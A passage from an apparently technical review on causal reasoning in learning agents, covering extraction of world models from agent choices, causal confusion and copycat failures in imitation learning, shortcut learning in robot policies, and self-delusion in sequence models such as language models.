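For P = 0.5, the error is at most 0.10 for an agent with no failures at depth 51. At depth 5,001, the limit falls to about 0.014, even if the agent succeeds only half as often as it could. Even an unreliable agent must therefore have learned the probabilities accurately if it can achieve very long goals.

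To see where the formula comes from, suppose that a service fails repeatedly and each restart brings it back with probability 0.55. The observer gives the agent a goal that it can meet either by pressing button A first and then having at most k successes in 25 restarts, or by pressing button B first and then having more than k. The agent's first action shows which alternative it considers more likely. An optimal agent presses B when k is 13, because the chance of more than 13 successes is 54%, and A when k is 14. The observer divides 14 by 25 and estimates the probability as 0.56.

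An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 may choose the worse alternative as long as that alternative is at least half as likely as the better one. It could then switch at 13, 14 or 15, which gives estimates from 0.52 to 0.60. With more restarts, the range of k where the two alternatives are similarly likely becomes a smaller share of the total, so depth can make up for a high failure rate.

However, the agent may know little about rare events. If a restart destroys data 1% of the time, the limit on the error at depth 51 is about 0.02, twice that probability, so an agent could meet every condition of the theorem and still act as if restarts never destroyed data.

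Agents with only immediate goals do not need a world model. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that is optimal for every goal it must reach with its next action, and prove that its choices imply no bounds on any transition probability. If all actions lead to a state with the same probability, for example, every choice is optimal for reaching it, so the agent's choices are consistent with any value of that probability. Similarly, to bring a service back with its next action, an agent has to know that leaving it alone works better than restarting it, but not how often each works.

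Richens and colleagues tested the extraction method in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, using agents trained on 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. All of these agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still worked fairly well. For goals of depth 50, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least training to 0.034 for those with the most. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a world model from an agent's choices alone. But each agent had been built to learn such a model and plan with it, so the experiment does not show that an agent built without one would acquire it.

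### What follows for trained agents

Both theorems apply only to agents that already perform well across many interventions or goals. Richens and Everitt point out that training in many environments gives an agent a reason to learn a causal model, but the agent still can't learn one that its training data do not determine. The agent that trusts the operators' log and always restarts the service performs too badly for the theorems to apply, so they don't imply that it understands anything about load.

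It is also hard to tell whether an agent meets the conditions. A benchmark score is an average over a sample of tasks, but the theorems require a limit on failure that holds for every intervention or goal in a large set. The 20-state experiment suggests that good average performance might be enough, at least in an environment that small.

The theorems also don't fully cover hidden confounders. The theorem about goals requires the agent to see the whole state, which for the web service would include load, so there would be no hidden confounder. Richens and colleagues write that it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about variables it can't see. The robust-agents theorem allows hidden variables, but only for an agent that responds well to interventions on them. Such an agent would have to choose correctly when told that somebody had forced load to be high, without ever having observed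 load.

The world model in the theorem about goals also contains less causal knowledge than the one in the robust-agents theorem. Transition probabilities describe what follows from the agent's own actions, but they don't determine how variables within the same state affect each other. An agent could know exactly how often a restart leads to low memory use and fast responses, and still not know whether memory use affects response time or the reverse. It could plan restarts for any goal, but might make mistakes if an engineer freed memory by a method that was not among its own actions. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

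Even if an observer can extract a model from an agent's choices, the agent may not reason with that model. A huge table listing the best first action for every goal would produce the same choices, so the observer could extract the same probabilities from it, even though looking up an action involves no prediction. Richens and colleagues accept this point. They prove that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

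Evidence that an agent uses a world model has to come from examining the agent's internals. Richens and Everitt cite experiments on a neural network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. When researchers altered the network's internal representation of the board, its predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions outside its training data. This suggests that the network uses a representation of the current state. The result is weaker evidence of a world model in the sense used here, which must predict the state that an action will lead to.

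The extraction method may also help find an agent's mistakes. Richens and colleagues show that if an agent acts consistently on a false model of its environment, the method recovers that false model. Before an agent restarts anything, an operator could in principle discover that it wrongly believes restarts help.

### Predicting an agent's choices in new settings

Developers usually observe an agent in a few familiar settings, not under every possible intervention. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) work out what can be inferred from such observations about the agent's choices in other settings. The paper assumes that the agent maximises expected utility according to some world model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the familiar setting. The observer knows the agent's utility function and those effects,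 but not the rest of the model.

In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how often patients recover under each, and how recovery goes together with blood pressure. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which gives everybody healthy blood pressure. Two different world models fit everything the AI has seen:

| Recovery rate | Treatment 0 | Treatment 1 |
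|---|---|---|
| Familiar setting, all patients | 40% | 60% |
| Familiar setting, patients with healthy blood pressure | 50% | 100% |
| With the second drug, according to the first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, according to the second model | 80% | 40% |

If the AI has learned the second model, it will switch to treatment 0. An observer might not expect this, because treatment 1 does better in both rows for the familiar setting. But only 40% of patients naturally have healthy blood pressure, and the familiar setting gives no information about how the other 60% would respond if a drug made their blood pressure healthy. So the AI might expect anything from 40% to 100% recovery with treatment 1, and from 20% to 80% with treatment 0.

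The observer can rule out a choice only if its highest possible recovery rate is below the lowest possible rate for some alternative. If the 50% and 100% stayed the same but more than two thirds of patients naturally had healthy blood pressure, the ranges would no longer overlap, and the observer could be sure that the agent would not choose treatment 0. Observing the agent in several environments also narrows the ranges. Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent knows only that something about a variable has changed, not how, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much data there is from the familiar setting.

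The same approach applies to what an agent believes about harm and fairness. Bellot and colleagues count a decision as harmful to a patient who would have done better under a different one. In the example, the AI might believe that choosing treatment 1 over treatment 0 harms nobody, or that it harms 40% of patients. (Their general formula for harm is wrong as printed, because it gives 100% harm when both treatments always work.) For fairness, they ask whether the AI believes a patient's outcome would have been the same if the patient had belonged to another group. Observing the AI's behaviour never settles this, because any behaviour is consistent with both a belief in perfect fairness and a belief in considerable unfairness.

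These results matter for safety because developers often test an agent in one setting and then use it in another. Even if the agent is competent, rational and pursues exactly the utility its developers measured, good behaviour in tests may not rule out a dangerous choice later. The uncertainty grows if the agent has learned to pursue something that only resembles the intended utility. Suppose the AI pursues its own measure of health, and at least 90% of patients who recover count as healthy by that measure. The AI could then prefer treatment 0 by up to 64 percentage points, compared with 40 if it pursued recovery itself.

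The medical example is consistent with the theorems that allow an observer to extract a model. Those theorems require the agent's choices under many interventions or goals, whereas the example gives its choices in only one environment with one goal. Bellot and colleagues see their results as a reason to design or infer an agent's world model, for instance by building it as a separate component that developers can inspect.

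## Experiments with imitation: copying what accompanies an expert's action

The clone of the web service's operators did worse than the operators because it had no data on the load. A clone can also fail when it has all the information the expert had, because the recordings may not show which parts of that information the expert was responding to. This failure is a form of causal misidentification, or causal confusion, which means treating a correlate or an effect as a cause. Research on the problem in imitation learning starts with *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019).

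"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" gives the example of two neural networks that learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. Network A sees the road and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B sees the same images with the dashboard covered. Network A learns to brake when the light is on and scores well on the recordings, but on the road it fails to brake for pedestrians because the light stays off until the car brakes. Network B drives well despite having less information.

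The example is imaginary, but past actions create similar correlates in many recorded tasks. Each action changes what the expert sees next, and a driver who is braking in one frame is usually still braking in the next. Anything that reveals the last action, such as a brake light or a few earlier frames, therefore helps to predict the next one. These clues stay reliable as long as the expert is driving, even in recordings held back from training. Once the policy drives, they reflect its own last action instead. (Self-delusion, in which a model treats its own action as evidence about a hidden fact, is a related error.)

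### More information, worse performance

To test this, de Haan and colleagues added the previous action to the inputs of five standard tasks: MountainCar (a weak car must climb out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained two identical networks on the same demonstrations. One received the previous action, either as an extra number or as a small symbol on the game screen. The other received random noise in place of the number, or the screen without the symbol.

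Both networks predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on recordings not used in training. The network that was not given the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The network that was given the previous action needed many more demonstrations to match that performance, or never matched it. In Pong, it predicted the expert's actions better than the other network but played worse.

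The damage varies greatly between tasks. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on 15 Atari games with human demonstrations. Showing the clone the previous action lowered its average score in every game, by 64% in DemonAttack but only 1% in Freeway.

For evidence from more realistic driving, de Haan and colleagues reproduce results by Wang and colleagues, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. One policy saw the car's recent path and the other did not:

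| Input | Validation perplexity | Distance driven | Interventions | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With history | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| Without history | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |

The policy with history predicted the expert better (lower perplexity is better) but drove about half as far as the policy without it. Ordinary overfitting would have made its predictions on new recordings worse. The collision counts vary too much (±5.72 with history and ±2.55 without) to be more than weak evidence on their own, but the policy with history also did worse on the other driving measures. The comparison does not show what in the history misled the policy.

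### The copycat problem

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) studies the case where the misleading clue is the expert's previous action. Suppose a driver waits at a red light for 60 frames and then drives for 40. A policy that always repeats the previous action gets every frame right except the one where the driver sets off, but if it controlled the car, it would never set off.

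They looked for this behaviour in six simulated robot tasks, using clones that saw the two most recent observations. For each task they trained another network to predict an action from the nine actions before it. If the clones were copying, their actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and in all six tasks they were. In the Hopper task, the mean squared error of the predictions was 0.0086 for the expert and 0.0011 for the clone. Clones that were more predictable relative to their expert tended to earn a smaller share of the expert's reward. Some clones trained to make a robot run never started moving.

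This is suggestive, but a robot that has stalled for some other reason also acts predictably, so predictability could be a result of failure as well as a cause.

### One policy for every causal graph

The remedy that de Haan and colleagues propose is to find out which inputs the expert responds to. With n input variables, each of which either influences the expert or does not, there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. The method has four steps:

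1. Train one network to act as a policy for every graph. For each training example, draw a random string G of n zeros and ones. The network receives the inputs with those marked 0 blanked out, together with G itself, and learns to predict the expert's action. In symbols, the policy for graph G is π_G(X) = f(X ⊙ G, G), where ⊙ multiplies each input by its zero or one.
2. Pick a graph, let its policy act for one episode, and record the total reward.
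3. Fit a linear regression that estimates how much each variable raises or lowers the reward when the policy can see it.
4. Pick further graphs, favouring those the regression rates highly, and repeat. At the end, keep the most probable graph.

In the driving example with two variables, pedestrians and the brake light, the policy that sees only pedestrians might earn a reward of 1 and the other three policies 0. The regression would then give pedestrians a weight of +0.5 and the light −0.5, so the method would keep pedestrians and drop the light. Because the regression treats the variables' contributions as additive, the method does not have to try every graph, of which there would be more than a billion with 30 variables.

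A second version replaces the trial runs with questions to the expert. It collects states by running a mixture of the policies, selects the states where the policies disagree most, and asks the expert what to do in them. An empty road with the brake light on would be a good state to ask about, because the answer "don't brake" counts against every graph in which the light affects the action.

With trial runs, the method found the correct variables in MountainCar and Hopper within tens of episodes. For the Atari games, another network first compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the method matched a clone that used the same compression but was trained without the symbol. In Enduro, it improved on the misled clone. Asking the expert questions helped in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

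The method depends on inputs that separate causes from nuisance variables. When the researchers scrambled MountainCar's inputs so that each number mixed several variables, the reward fell from −137 to −145 when the method used trial runs and from −140 to −165 when it used questions to the expert. Trial runs also require a trustworthy reward and a setting where failure is safe, since one of the candidate driving policies brakes only when the brake light is already on.

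The recordings alone could not have shown which variables influence the expert. Under a standard test, a variable influences the expert if it still helps to predict the action once the previous state and action are known. But MountainCar's previous state and action completely determine its current state, so no current variable can add information. The two true causes appeared to add 0.013 and 0.019 bits, and the nuisance variable 0.027. Faithfulness can therefore fail because of determinism, even when no effects cancel out.

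### Asking the expert about the policy's own mistakes

An older remedy, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation; Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011), does not look for causes. The policy acts, the expert labels the states it reaches with the correct action, and the policy trains again on the old and new data. If the policy sits braking on an empty road, the expert labels those frames "drive", and the brake light stops being a good predictor of the expert's action.

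DAgger needs many labels. In tests by de Haan and colleagues, it needed hundreds for MountainCar and tens of thousands for Hopper to earn rewards similar to their method's, which needed far fewer. It also needs an expert who can say what to do in situations the policy has created, some of which may be dangerous.

### What later remedies need to know

Wen and colleagues avoid both questions and trial runs by assuming that the misleading clue is the previous action. They train an encoder, the part of the policy that turns observations into internal features, against a second network that predicts the previous action from those features and the current action. Because the second network already receives the current action, removing information that the two actions share would not make its predictions worse. The encoder instead learns to remove the additional information about the previous action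 that makes copying easy. This method works with recordings alone, but it does not target other misleading clues, such as a background object.

In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) hide misleading features from the imitator without knowing in advance which ones are misleading. They must be able to set the starting state of each demonstration, which they randomise to see which observed features vary with it. The method keeps a feature visible if the feature and the expert's next actions both vary with the same aspect of the starting state, and hides it throughout if not. They prove that, under their assumptions, this never hides a feature the expert uses, though it may leave misleading ones visible. Because the experimenter intervenes only at the start, they have to assume that the expert responds to the same things at every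 step. The method also needs observations that are already divided into separate features, so it is hard to apply to raw images.

An imitator can also learn from where the expert looks. Banayeeanzade and colleagues recorded players' eye movements and added a training penalty that steers the network's activity towards the parts of the image the player looked at. On average, this raised scores over plain cloning by 27% in the Atari games that showed the previous action on screen and by 13% in the normal games. But in 11 of the 15 games, the gaze-trained clone that saw the previous action still scored below a plain clone that did not. In simulated driving, the improvement was 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% under new combinations of weather and lighting.

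The method assumes that the expert does not look at irrelevant things. It can discount a symbol in the corner of the screen, but its developers say it is not designed for the copycat problem, where the clue is spread over time.

Teachers can also point out the relevant objects. In *CIVIL* (2025), Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues consider a robot that learns to fetch a coffee cup which always stands beside a bowl, and so may learn to reach for the place next to the bowl instead of for the cup. In their method, the teacher attaches markers to the objects that matter or names them aloud, and software blanks out the rest of the image. A second network then learns to extract the same features from ordinary images, so the robot can work without markers.

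In a simulated test, the robot practised picking up a red block from the left and right of a table. After 120 demonstrations, it almost always succeeded when the block was in the centre, while the rival methods succeeded less than 20% of the time. Part of the advantage may come from extra data, because the robot had also trained on images of randomly arranged scenes labelled with the block's position, and plain cloning had no such labels. The method also relies on teachers knowing, and remembering to mention, everything that guides their actions.

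### Causal mistake or distribution shift?

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, attribute the failures in these experiments to covariate shift, a change in the distribution of a policy's inputs, and deny that the failures are causal. In the standard account, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) also gives, a policy's deviations lead it into states that the expert rarely or never visited, where it performs worse. Feedback makes this worse. For example, if a car brakes by mistake, the policy's next input shows that the car has just braked, so the policy keeps braking.

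If a policy trained by behavioral cloning errs in a fraction ε of cases, its expected number of errors can grow with the square of the task's length, reaching T²ε over T steps. DAgger can keep the number to Tε. For ε = 0.001 and T = 100, these limits are 10 and 0.1 errors.

Their main objection is to the word "confounder", which de Haan and colleagues apply to the previous state and action, since these influence what the expert sees now. But the learner in de Haan and colleagues' experiments can observe all the relevant variables, so there is no hidden confounder, and P(action | do(state)) equals P(action | state). Given unlimited data that cover every kind of state, a sufficiently flexible clone would recover the expert's policy. For example, recordings of cars with faulty brake lights would teach it to ignore the light.

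Spencer and colleagues also repeated earlier experiments with better optimisation and different networks, and report that plain cloning gave reasonable results. With 25 demonstrations, it scored −107.8 on MountainCar, where the expert scored −99.6, and 3,258 on Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. These figures are for the standard tasks, where the clones of de Haan and colleagues also approached the expert, so they do not measure how cloning performs with the previous action added.

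By contrast, de Haan and colleagues argue that the shift does so much harm because the policy relies on the wrong variable. A driver that responded only to pedestrians would cope with the same change in the brake light's behaviour. They prove, assuming faithfulness, that a model that correctly predicts the expert's action under every intervention on the inputs must have the correct graph. In their experiments, hiding the misleading variable restored most of the lost performance without new demonstrations.

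The two accounts are compatible. If the recordings never show the light on without braking, several policies fit them equally well, and the shift reveals which one the network has learned. Spencer and colleagues are right that nothing needs to be hidden for this to happen, but a network that brakes because the light is on has still treated an effect as a cause.

The distinction matters more for choosing a remedy. Spencer and colleagues propose using a simulator to find out which states the policy visits, then giving more weight to recordings of those states. This works only if the expert at least occasionally visits every state the policy reaches. They agree that the policy needs further help from the expert if the recordings contain no such states. They also concede that cloning performs poorly, even with unlimited data, when the expert sees something the learner cannot. The operators' load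 is an example.

### Robot policies that ignore their instructions

Newer robot policies combine camera images with written instructions and learn from far larger collections of recordings, but they can still rely on the wrong cue. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of more than a million episodes. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently did a task from a different part of the collection instead, picking up a Coke can.

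Their explanation is that different groups recorded different tasks with their own cameras and backgrounds, so the scene often gives away the task and the policy can ignore the instruction. They quantify this for a collection with two equally large parts that share no tasks or viewpoints. Within each part, task and viewpoint are independent. On a scale from 0 to 1, the association between task and viewpoint across the whole collection is

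4 / (C + 4)

where C adds up the variety of tasks and viewpoints within each part, measured as entropy in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each part, C is 0 and the association is 1. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each part, C is 8 and the association falls to one third.

They then produced the mistake on a real robot arm. They fine-tuned the policy π0 on demonstrations of one instruction filmed from viewpoint A and another filmed from viewpoint B. When they gave the second instruction from viewpoint A, the robot carried out the first. It succeeded in 20% of such swapped tests. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised this to 75% and eliminated the observed shortcut. The viewpoint no longer determined the task in the training data, so the policy had to use the instruction. Adding artificially generated images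 from the missing viewpoints instead raised success from 20% to 55%.

More variety does not help if it preserves the association. In a simulated test, the researchers increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but gave each task its own viewpoint. The success rate of a smaller policy on new combinations of task and viewpoint fell to zero.

The problem has persisted into 2026. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (Guo, Dong and colleagues, 2026) cites findings that policies of this type are largely insensitive to changes in the wording of instructions. In the paper's own experiment, a small network learns from a human operator's takeovers to add corrections to the actions proposed by a large policy whose weights stay fixed. The training target is the operator's action minus the proposed action. If the network also receives the proposed action as an input, it can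 cancel that action, and must then learn the operator's whole behaviour from a few takeovers.

In a simulated task of placing a thermal pad, the large policy alone succeeded 57.5% of the time. Success fell to 40.0% with a correction network that received the proposed action as input, but rose to 95.0% with one that received only the size of the proposed movement. These figures come from few trials, and the pads covered more of the target area with the worse network (50.9%) than with the policy alone (39.3%). Whether this is causal misidentification is also debatable, since the proposed action is part of the training target. But the result resembles the earlier ones because an extra input made the system fail more often.

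In a real socket-insertion task, the same approach raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human corrections. A version of DAgger that retrained the large policy on two hours of corrections reached 20.0%.

Experiments with a planted nuisance variable give the clearest evidence of causal misidentification, because researchers know which input is misleading and can remove it. These experiments show that a policy can predict an expert's actions almost perfectly while responding to the wrong inputs, but not how common this is in ordinary recordings, where the same input may be both useful and misleading. For instance, a driving policy may need earlier frames to judge the speed of other cars, but those frames also reveal its own last action.

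The Coke can example shows that such mistakes also arise in data where nobody planted a clue. But Xing and colleagues could not determine which features of the full collection the policies relied on. Their third-object remedy worked in an experiment where they already knew that the viewpoint caused the mistakes. To use it on a large collection, developers would first have to find out which associations to break.

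## Experiments with sequence models: self-delusion and learned experimentation

A clone of an expert can fail because it responds to the wrong input, but it can also fail when it predicts the expert as well as the recordings allow. A sequence model learns to predict the next item in a record from the items before it. It becomes an agent when its prediction of the expert's next action is used as its own action. Large language models work this way when they write text. Once the model acts, the record contains its own actions as well as the expert's. The same prediction rule can then lead to self-delusion, because the model treats what it has just done as evidence about a hidden fact.

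### The prize-or-frog problem

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the error with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, and both arrangements are equally likely. An expert knows where the prize is and always opens that box. Recordings of the expert show which box was opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. The expert opens box 1 in half of the recordings and box 2 in the other half, and finds a prize every time.

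A model trained on these recordings predicts outcomes perfectly when it observes the expert, so if the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model has to choose a box itself, it has no information about where the prize is and picks at random. If it picks box 1, the record is the same as if the expert had chosen that box, so the model predicts a prize with certainty.

Bayes' rule shows where this goes wrong. Let θ be the box with the prize and a the box opened. Conditioning on the action uses the expert's rule, under which a = 1 happens only if θ = 1:

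P(θ = 1 | a = 1) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0) = 1

Treating the action as an intervention removes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice. The model picks box 1 half the time wherever the prize is:

P(θ = 1 | do(a = 1)) = (0.5 × 0.5) / (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.5

| After the model opens box 1 | Conditioning on the action | Treating it as an intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the prize is in box 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
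| Probability that the prize is in box 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Predicted chance of finding the prize | 1 | 0.5 |

The last figure comes from the back-door adjustment formula, with the prize's location as the adjusting variable: 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.5. Which column is right depends on the causal graph. If someone put the prize in the chosen box after the choice, opening box 1 would determine where the prize is, and conditioning would give the correct answer.

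With only one choice to make, the delusion is harmless, because any choice wins half the time. It does damage when the model has to learn from results. Ortega and colleagues show this with a row of five slot machines, one of which pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If o is the result of a play and θ is now the best machine, the two ways of updating are

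P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "equal once the probabilities are scaled to add up to 1". The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have played that machine.

Suppose the model initially gives each machine a 20% chance of being the best, then plays machine 3 and wins nothing. If it treats its action as an intervention, the probability that machine 3 is best falls to 8%. If it conditions on the action instead, the probability rises to 33%. The loss divides the odds that machine 3 is best by three, but conditioning on the choice multiplies them by six, because an expert is six times as likely to play a machine if it is the best.

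Ortega and colleagues show three sample runs of 20 rounds for each method. Two of the three conditioning runs settled on a wrong machine, and one of those produced only five wins. All three intervention runs ended up mostly playing the best machine. The intervention method is Thompson sampling, a standard way to explore. It draws a guess about which machine is best, in proportion to the guess's current probability, and does what the expert would do if that guess were right.

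Language models face the same problem because writers usually know things they have not yet written. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that lacks the information to identify a research paper's author and outputs the guess "Maxwell". Its context now contains a sentence naming Maxwell as the author. Such a sentence is good evidence in text written by people, so the model may continue as if the guess were true.

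### When no delusion arises, and how to train it away

The two formulas agree whenever P(a | θ) is the same for every θ that is still possible. This happens if the model can see the hidden fact or soon infer it from its observations, or if the expert's choices never depended on anything hidden. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be negligible in many practical domains because observations there are rich enough to identify the task.

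In other cases they propose a different way of training:

1. The model chooses an action, and the environment responds to that action.
2. The model learns to predict the response that really occurred.
3. An expert who knows the hidden fact reveals what they would have done, and the model learns to predict that. Its own action goes into the record, but it is not a training target.

In the box problem, the model would find a frog half the time and learn to predict the prize with probability 0.5. The procedure resembles DAgger's expert labelling. But DAgger's advantage shrinks as the clone's predictions improve, while self-delusion persists no matter how flexible the model is or how much data it has.

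The procedure needs an expert available during training. Ortega and colleagues describe training from recordings alone as an open problem, and the box example shows why. Suppose the expert opens box 2 in a recording, but the model opens box 1. The recording does not show the result of opening box 1. The trainers could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 1, but the prize was in box 1 in that recording. The spliced record would teach the model that whichever box it opens contains a prize.

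### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues reduced the error without an expert by retraining a model on the results of its own actions. In their padlock game, a player flips one of 15 switches per turn, and the lock opens as soon as the switches match a secret code. Ten switches have the same target in every game, while the other five get new random targets each time. The training recordings show experts who know the whole code and need at most 15 moves. A small transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, can learn the ten fixed targets from these recordings but can only guess the other five. After guessing, it predicts that the lock will open, because the lock always opened for the experts.

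The researchers then trained the model further on games it had played itself, with failures labelled as failures. They measured delusion using the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's predicted probabilities of the lock opening and the true probabilities. This divergence is zero when the two agree.

| Training | Delusion measure | Locks opened |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.3863 | 16.28% |
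| Expert games, then the model's own games | 0.1773 | 17.05% |
| Random play only | not given | 0.05% |

For scale, a model that was certain of an event with a true probability of one quarter would score 1.3863. Retraining cut the delusion to about an eighth, but the model hardly played any better. A player who set the ten known switches correctly and then flipped each of the others once would pass through 6 of the 32 remaining combinations and open the lock 19% of the time. So the retrained model estimated its chances much more accurately but had not learned to search for the code. The expert games were still useful, because a model that started from random play almost never opened the lock (third row).

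Douglas and colleagues also prove that retraining removes the delusion in principle. Let o be what the expert saw, a the action and s the result. A model trained on the expert learns

P(s | a) = Σₒ P(s | a, o) P(o | a)

When the model acts without seeing o, the true probability of s is

Σₒ P(s | a, o) P(o)

In games that the model itself played, a and o are independent, so the recorded frequencies match this second expression. The proof requires that each game have a new hidden fact and that the environment return a real result. Retraining without real results could do harm. Ortega and colleagues warn that if a language model's own text enters its next training corpus, training on it will only confirm the model's delusions.

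A related error occurs when the hidden fact is who is acting. Douglas and colleagues describe a game in which a player picks a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, a heart on the first turn wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. Suppose a model learns from players who choose at random and is then asked to play as a winner would. Only a third of the winners started with a diamond, because most players who did so later picked a heart and lost. The model therefore starts with a diamond a third of the time, although it would always pick two more and win. Retraining it on its own winning games raises that share to a half, then to two thirds, and eventually to 1. In noughts and crosses against a random opponent, two rounds of retraining raised such a model's average score from 0.71 to 0.83 when it moved first, with a draw counting as half a win.

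### Learning to experiment from recordings

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model trained only on recordings can sometimes learn to act well even where causes are hidden. They compare this to learning to be a scientist from a textbook that describes past experiments. Their agents imitated recordings of an expert who first experiments and then pursues a goal, and the agents could then do the same in environments with new causal graphs.

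Each environment has five variables, A to E, with a new random graph and new arrow strengths. For five steps the expert sets one variable after another to +4 or −4 and sees how all of them respond. The expert then learns which variable to maximise, works out from the results which intervention will raise it most, and performs it. The agents learned by behavioural cloning, so they never acted during training.

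To test whether agents could use a causal link they had not seen in training, the researchers excluded from training every graph in which D affects E, even indirectly. D and E could still be correlated through a common cause, but setting D never changed E. A clone could therefore have fitted all the recordings with a policy that never set D to raise E. In the test graphs, D was the strongest influence on E, and in one version it was also the best variable to set. Each variable had its own input and its own actions, so the network's design did not help it apply what it had learned about other pairs to D and E.

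The agents nevertheless earned close to the highest possible reward on the test graphs. They might have done this with a simpler rule, so Lampinen and colleagues compared their choices with four alternatives:

- Repeat the intervention that had given the target its highest value.
- Choose the intervention that had changed the target most, reversing its sign if the target fell.
- Choose the variable with the steepest regression slope when each is compared with the target separately.
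- Do the same with a single regression that controls for the other variables.

The agents made the best choice significantly more often than any of these rules did. They did much worse when the researchers replaced the five interventions, in both training and testing, with five steps of watching the variables change by themselves, though still better than with no information at all.

Variety in the recordings also mattered. The main training set contained 1,277 different graphs. Agents trained on 428 graphs handled the new link less well, and those trained on 195 did poorly.

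Another experiment had ten variables, and a cue marked the five that mattered. The agents learned to test each of those five once and ignore the others, even for combinations of relevant variables that had never appeared in training.

### What explanations add

In a harder set of tasks, the agent sees an image of objects that differ in colour, shape and texture. Only one of these properties counts in each game, and the agent gets a reward for picking the object that is unique in that property. It can experiment by transforming an object to make it unique in one property and then checking whether picking it earns the reward. Lampinen and colleagues also trained the agents to predict written explanations, such as that shape determines the reward and the chosen object is the only square. Agents trained without the explanations learned much less well.

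Explanations can even show an agent which feature matters when the recorded actions do not. In one set of recordings, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three could have determined the reward. In later tests, a different object was unique in each feature. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those that had learned to predict explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture. The explanations have to be correct, because they supply causal information that the recordings lack.

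The researchers also turned the task into text for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict the next word. In the prompt's four example games, the property that earned the reward was always one of two, for instance colour or shape, while in the test game it was the third. Chinchilla could carry out the experiments and choose correctly in the final round, but when the new property earned the reward, it needed examples that included explanations or step-by-step reasoning.

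This is weaker evidence than the result for graphs. The researchers chose the best of ten prompts for each condition, based on practice games with the familiar properties. The expert in the examples also tested colour, shape and texture every time, so Chinchilla had already seen the third property tested, and only the result was new. In another version, the expert stopped testing after finding the right property. When texture was the new property, the examples therefore never showed a test of it, and performance fell drastically.

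### Why both results hold

The expert with the boxes knows something that can be inferred from the recording only through the expert's choice, whereas the expert with the graphs starts out not knowing the graph. The order of the experiments does not depend on the graph, so P(a | θ) is the same for every graph and drops out of the update. When the expert later pursues the goal, the choice depends on the graph only through results already in the record. A clone can read those results too, so treating its own actions as the expert's does not distort its beliefs about the graph.

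Recordings can therefore teach an agent how to find causes without revealing the causes in a new environment. Suppose engineers at many web services did not know whether restarts help. At each service, they tossed a coin after every failure to decide whether to restart, and after a while they adopted whichever choice had worked better. An agent that cloned them could learn to run the same trial at a service it had never seen, but it would still have to run the trial to find out whether restarts help there. It would not learn this method by cloning operators who could see the load.

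This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem, because the recordings contain the results of interventions. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the experimental data in a scientific paper are still interventional for someone who only reads the paper. They leave open whether the approach would work with larger graphs, feedback loops or a less restricted choice of experiments. Their expert was also close to optimal, and the agents had as many recordings as they could use.

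Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, report a result that fits this explanation. They trained a small language model on 32,000 runs of UCB, an algorithm for slot-machine problems that favours options it has rarely tried. The model's regret was about the same as UCB's. UCB chooses using only past results, and the model could see all of them.

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026) reviews methods in which a language model learns from a better-informed copy of itself. It similarly concludes that giving the teacher extra information is safe if the student can reconstruct that information from what it perceives when in use.

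### Does reinforcement learning remove self-delusion?

Reinforcement learning trains an agent on its own actions and the rewards that follow. According to the padlock argument, this should weaken self-delusion, and Douglas and colleagues suggest that this is one reason such training improves language models. Tests from 2025 and 2026 partly support this idea, but they measure related errors, and none involves a fact that was known to the experts in the model's training data but hidden from the model.

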